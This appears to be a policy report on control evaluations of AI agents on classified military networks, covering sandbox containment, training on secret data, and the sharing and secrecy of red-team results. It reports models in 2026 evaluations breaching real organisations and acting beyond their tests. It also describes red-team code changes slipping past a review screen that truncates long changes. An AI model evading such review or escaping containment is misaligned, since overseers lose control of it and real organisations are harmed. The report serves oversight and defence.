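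Sharing is the strongest part of the analogy. If ten offices each built a sandbox, the department would pay for ten sets of secure computers and wait for ten approvals. With one shared range, the department would face most of that cost and delay only once, and each office would bring only its own reports, permissions and reviewers. A permanent range could also keep a trained staff and repeat old attempts whenever a model changed.

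Cyber ranges are a less useful model for the content of a test environment. A cyber range mostly has to reproduce machines, and its simulated users can send each other meaningless email because the attackers know they are in an exercise. But an AI assistant has to read the email, so if the messages make no sense, its summaries won't either, and nobody can judge whether it left out a warning. A range for AI agents would therefore need writers and former analysts as well as network engineers.

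### If the model itself becomes secret

A model trained on classified data could itself contain secrets, in addition to those in the reports and the network. In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing a plan for secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data. At the time, models could read classified data on classified networks but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

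The appeal of training models on classified data is accuracy. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the example of a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about. A model trained on reports of the past situation could give a more detailed answer than one trained only on public sources.

Under the plan, the training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. MIT Technology Review (2026) warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

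Training the assistant on classified data would greatly limit who could test it. If the assistant only reads a Secret report, the office can delete the report and the model is unchanged, so an uncleared specialist can study an identical copy anywhere. If the assistant has trained on the report, traces of it may remain in the model's weights, and it would be hard to prove that they were gone. The government would then almost certainly have to treat the model as being as secret as the data. Independent evaluators without clearances could no longer run the model or examine its internals, and neither could most of the developer's own safety staff.

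The unclassified replica would also lose much of its value, because the red team would be using a different model from the one in use. Training on classified data might make the real assistant better at the office's work, so the red team's attempts based on the public version could be too weak.

It would also create a forbidden outcome that is harder to guard against. An assistant trained on reports from two secret programmes might reveal one of them in a summary for an analyst cleared only for the other, without opening or sending any file. Permissions on mailboxes and folders would not stop that, so the office would need safeguards that check what the assistant writes.

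The Pentagon could keep some outside testing because it planned to try the training on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Uncleared specialists could test the version trained on that data, and a cleared team could repeat a sample of their tests on the secret version. If the results differed greatly, the outside tests would no longer apply to the secret version. The Pentagon could also avoid most of the problem by letting the assistant look up reports as needed instead of training it on them.

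### Keeping the test contained

A test environment also has to keep the test from harming anyone outside it. In 2026, models acted on real systems outside the test in evaluations by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI. Three of these cases have useful lessons for anyone configuring an environment:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI now isolates such work more strictly and monitors all of it, with alerts to people who can stop a run.
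- Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured. Testers should confirm before each run that every system the model can reach belongs to the test.
- Agents in AISI's runs acted against real people and organisations over a live internet connection. A test that doesn't need the internet shouldn't have it, and one that does should normally use a simulated version.

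After the incidents were disclosed, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, citing greater uncertainty. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a pending AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

An isolated classified network would have prevented the worst effects of these three cases, because a model with no route to the internet can't attack an outside company. This is an advantage of the sandbox over a replica on ordinary office computers.

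Isolating the test from the internet doesn't isolate it from the rest of the Secret network, where the most damage would occur. If the sandbox shared a password or a storage system with the live network, a hostile model might use it to reach real reports. The sandbox should have its own hardware and accounts. Before the red team starts, someone should test whether a harmless program can escape. A mistake would also be harder to deal with than at a commercial company, because outside experts without clearances couldn't come in to help.

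In a live trial, the assistant works among real mailboxes and code instead of in a separate test environment, so the office has to rely on narrow permissions, dummy reports and a duty officer who has practised using the off switch.

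## Who may see the results?

The agency that owns the network would mostly decide who sees the results of a control evaluation, and it would probably classify much of the detail. This is often justified, because a thorough red-team report explains how to do damage. But some of the people who could repair the faults or check the repairs may not be allowed to read it.

### Why results become classified

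Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information about military operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. A single test result can involve all three. If the red team tampers with a script that routes reports, it has to describe the harm by explaining which desk stopped receiving which reports. That could reveal whom the office watches and how it collects information about them.

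The rule on combined facts, which made the office hard to copy, also applies to results. An office may use an AI agent, have one person review the agent's work at night, and handle missile warnings. Each fact may be harmless on its own, but someone who knows all three has a fairly good idea of when and where to interfere.

The same order forbids officials to classify something just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce here because a flaw in the safeguards is usually both legitimately secret and embarrassing. People with authorised access can formally challenge a classification, so the scorer could object if the office hid too much. It would be easier to agree on which facts will be secret before the test, when nobody knows yet who will look bad.

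### Who needs to know about one fault

In the invented example, four of the red team's 300 harmful code changes went into use. Suppose they got through because the screen the developer supplied for approving changes cuts off the end of long ones. All four got through at night, when one reviewer was on duty, and one of the changes would have delayed warnings from a particular source.

An official could probably release a description of the fault in the screen because it concerns a commercial product, but the staffing and the source would stay secret.

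#### The developer

The developer needs to know that the screen cuts off long changes, but not which script the red team altered. The office could give the company's cleared engineers the full report over a classified network, and have the scorer write an unclassified description for everyone else. The programmers who maintain the screen may have no clearance, and a cleared engineer can't simply repeat a Secret report to them.

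If the office tells the developer nothing, the fault stays in every copy of the product. The office could protect itself by banning long code changes, but other customers would still be exposed.

The government can inform a developer quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company's new model, Fable 5, was not safe for public use, and Anthropic disabled the model. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials were concerned users could get around the restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks and other harms, and that few specifics were known publicly.

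#### Other agencies

Another agency using the same product on a secret network should get the full finding, except perhaps the name of the source. The office can send it over a classified network. Intelligence agencies also write "tearline" versions of their reports, which leave out the most sensitive details so that more people can read them.

The second agency could try the four successful attempts on its own network in about eight hours, at two hours each. If one worked, the agency would know it had the same fault. Without access to those attempts, its red team might spend weeks finding the fault, or miss it.

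#### Congress

Members of Congress don't need a background investigation to see classified information, although their staff need clearances. The office could therefore send the full finding to the armed services or intelligence committees as a classified report. Congress needs the details of the screen less than it needs to know when the office learned of the fault, when the developer repaired it, and whether the assistant went into use in between. If Congress doesn't get this information, nobody outside the executive branch can challenge a decision to deploy the assistant despite the fault.

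Section 1533 requires briefings on the Pentagon's progress with its assessments, and a briefing on progress could easily leave out a failed test. Some pending bills would require more.

Congress has already had to consider AI security law without seeing how the administration tests models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for the testing rules. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that the government says GOLD EAGLE needs. GOLD EAGLE is apparently the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

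#### Allies

The United States could use existing intelligence-sharing channels to send an ally a version of the results marked with the countries allowed to read it. An ally that uses the same product would usually need only a description of the fault and how to fix it. NATO, for example, has its own version of Maven, which could have the same fault as the Pentagon's. Sharing this information would also help protect American secrets, which allied networks often hold.

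Allies can't count on seeing the results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allies outside the administration's testing process would have to guess how it works. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to the models. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, three of America's closest intelligence partners, got access to Anthropic's Mythos only around the beginning of June, according to CNAS.

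#### The public

The office could safely publish a short statement that it had tested an AI agent against a red team, that the agent's safeguards had failed on code changes, and that the developer had fixed the fault before launch. Other organisations would then know to check their own code reviews. Outsiders would also learn that such tests take place, which they couldn't tell if every result stayed secret.

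### The halt to CAISI's assessments

CAISI published assessments of frontier models until June 2026, when administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while they implemented that month's executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

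The reports give little explanation for the halt. The administration was worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks, and it had just ordered a new, classified way to measure that ability. But some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

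A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, at least temporarily (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Journal later reported that this too was on White House instructions.

Criticism also came from the president's own party. In Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His best example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which found significant security weaknesses in the Chinese company's models and helped American businesses avoid them. This is a good argument for publication, but publishing weaknesses in a foreign rival's models is much easier than publishing those of a model on the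 Pentagon's own networks.

The halt was still in force on November 8, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had begun asking why. CAISI can still publish some work on methods. On November 24 it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). By early December, there was no public sign that the model assessments had resumed.

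CAISI's published assessments were not control evaluations, so the halt isn't known to have kept any control results from the public. But outside researchers have lost a source that could help them judge how capable a red team needs to be. A cleared team could still ask CAISI directly, since CAISI's internal testing continued, according to the Journal.

### Secret thresholds and private rules

The same classified process sets both the June order's threshold for a "covered frontier model" and its cyber benchmark. Budd's letter says the NSA's director decides when officials may share assessments with developers and researchers, but the clearer reading of the order is that the director decides only which models are covered.

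A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning how close it was to the threshold. James Sanders of CNAS explains that officials must choose whether to raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only the most advanced models, or leave it fixed, so that it covers more and more models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that secrecy could let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out that the order also doesn't settle what happens when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered.

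The rules for companies are private too. On August 4, 2026, White House staff briefed industry on the new voluntary testing framework and said they would not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, published the next day, Tucker (2026) described the effort as work on secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure, so it may well limit what a company can say about its own test results.

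Secrecy could also make the framework less effective. According to Semafor, companies that were not briefed may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

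#### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The White House argued that parts of the testing had to be secret, and a spokesperson added that it would not share material with everyone just because it was unclassified (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The remark suggests that at least some of the material was not classified.

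The first release, in September, was 132 pages long, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

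Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, summarises the government's list of those records. One is the seven-page framework itself. The government says releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cites a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the protection for internal deliberations. Another 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may see a model early. The government considers these names confidential because they come from the companies' customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

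None of these records is known to concern safeguards on a military network, but the case shows that a records request would achieve little there. The refusal came 12 weeks after the request, and by then an office might already have replaced the model it tested.

### When another agency can rely on a result

Under section 1533, the Pentagon's assessment framework must let the department use other agencies' assessments. This could save a lot of money, and it makes sense for capability evaluations, since a model that can write hacking tools for one agency can very probably do so for another. But permission to use a result doesn't require the other agency to share it, and the people who would apply it may not be cleared to read it.

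Results about safeguards transfer less well, because they depend on the agency's own permissions and staff.

| What the second agency shares with the first | What it can reuse | What it has to test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model version | Capability results and known product faults | All its safeguards |
| The model, tools and permissions, but not the reviewers | Most results for automatic safeguards | Human review and the off switch |
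| The model, permissions, safeguards and workload | Most of the evaluation | A sample of the attempts, to confirm the match |
| The safeguards, but with a newer model | The old attempts, as a starting point | The new model's abilities, then attempts that match them |

Workload is easy to overlook. If the second agency's assistant produces 300 flags a day instead of the first office's 100, the agency's reviewers need about 25 staff hours a day instead of about eight. With the same number of staff, they would have to rush, so the first office's failure rate would no longer apply.

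A result from an unclassified network can be valid on a secret one if the software, permissions and people's habits are alike. If these differ too much, a result from one Secret network can be useless even on another Secret network. To know whether a result applies, the second agency needs a detailed description of the test conditions, which the office may have classified.

In May 2026 the administration considered having the Pentagon safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June order does not require this. Central testing would keep governments from repeating the same capability evaluations, but a city would still have to test its own safeguards. If the Pentagon could tell the city only that a model had passed, the city wouldn't know where to start testing them.

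### How much secrecy is justified

The best argument for secrecy is that an adversary can use a published weakness before anyone repairs it. A foreign service that had tampered with the assistant's model would gain a lot from knowing that the reviewers can't see the end of a long code change. Control evaluations add a less familiar problem, which is that the adversary may be the model itself. A detailed account of how safeguards failed, if published online, could end up in the training data of later models.

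Keeping a fault secret doesn't fix it. An adversary may find it independently, and meanwhile the developer and other users can't defend themselves against a fault they haven't been told about. Officials who face no outside questions may also keep putting off the repair.

A partial solution from software security is to tell the people who can repair a fault before telling the public. The clearinghouse in the June order is meant to confirm software vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. Davis Wright Tremaine compares it to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of critical infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos. The companies reportedly used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities, which could then be repaired before anyone reported them publicly.

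Publishing only after a repair works for the fault in the approval screen, because the developer can send every customer the same update. It doesn't work for the night shift's lack of a second reviewer, which an update can't fix. If the fault lies in how the model behaves, the developer may need months to retrain it and still not be sure the retraining worked. Waiting for a complete repair could then keep the weakness secret indefinitely.

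Waiting has also become riskier because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, AI models can turn some newly found vulnerabilities into working attacks far faster than people can. An office that expects secrecy to protect it for a year may get only a few weeks of protection.

Critics of the White House's secrecy often compare AI with medicines and cars. One Semafor columnist observes that the government doesn't approve drugs by secret methods, and the Associated Press notes that federal researchers share their crash-test data with the public. The comparison works well for test methods but less well for detailed results. A crash-test report helps people choose a car and is of little use to an enemy, while a report on how to get past an office's safeguards is useful mainly to that office and its enemies. The columnist doubts that the government is hiding much and thinks it has yet to work out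 good tests, but the secrecy makes this impossible to check.

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret rules invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company, so the public shouldn't simply trust it. Both are explaining their own side's lawsuit, but the point about mistakes doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If only the office and its supplier can read the evaluation, nobody else can notice mistakes such as the red team trying the same idea 30 times.

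In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, understandable safety benchmarks. He says he established CAISI, and he now runs an AI company. Publishing a control evaluation in full would go too far, because a developer could train its model on the red team's attempts, or an enemy could copy them. Sanders describes a more practical custom, in which evaluators often keep only the test questions secret. An office could similarly publish how it selected the red team, how many attempts it required and what failure rate it would accept, but keep the attempts secret.

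### Partial remedies

Unclassified summaries are the easiest remedy, but the office would be tempted to leave out bad results. The scorer should therefore write the summaries, and officials should be able to remove secrets but not change the verdict. If even a summary would identify the office, the Pentagon could combine several. It might report that it ran 12 control evaluations in a year, that five systems failed at first, and that the offices repaired four of them but the fifth went into use unrepaired. An enemy could do little with those numbers, and the public could ask why the fifth system was used without a repair.

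Developer staff with security clearances help most when a fault is complicated, because they can reproduce it on the classified copy and check that the repair works. Each supplier would need several cleared people, or one resignation could leave nobody allowed to repair a fault. These staff also know which weaknesses hurt their company most, so the scorer should keep an independent record of what they were told and when.

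The office can share a severity rating without details more widely than a full report. It could warn every agency using the product that the product has a severe, unrepaired fault affecting assistants with permission to change code. The warning has to include the permission, since the same fault is harmless in a chatbot that can only answer questions. An agency that received the warning could switch off code changes the same day, without knowing anything about the screen. However, an adversary who obtained a leaked warning would learn which part of the product to examine.

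Confidential reports to Congress protect the details best and can still have consequences, because the committees control the Pentagon's money. They are weaker as a public check, since members can't quote a classified report in a hearing, and few of their staff could judge how well a red team did its job. The scorer should send the report to the committees and the office at the same time, so that nobody can soften it first. If an official then approves the assistant despite a failure, the written reasons should go to the committees before the assistant is deployed.
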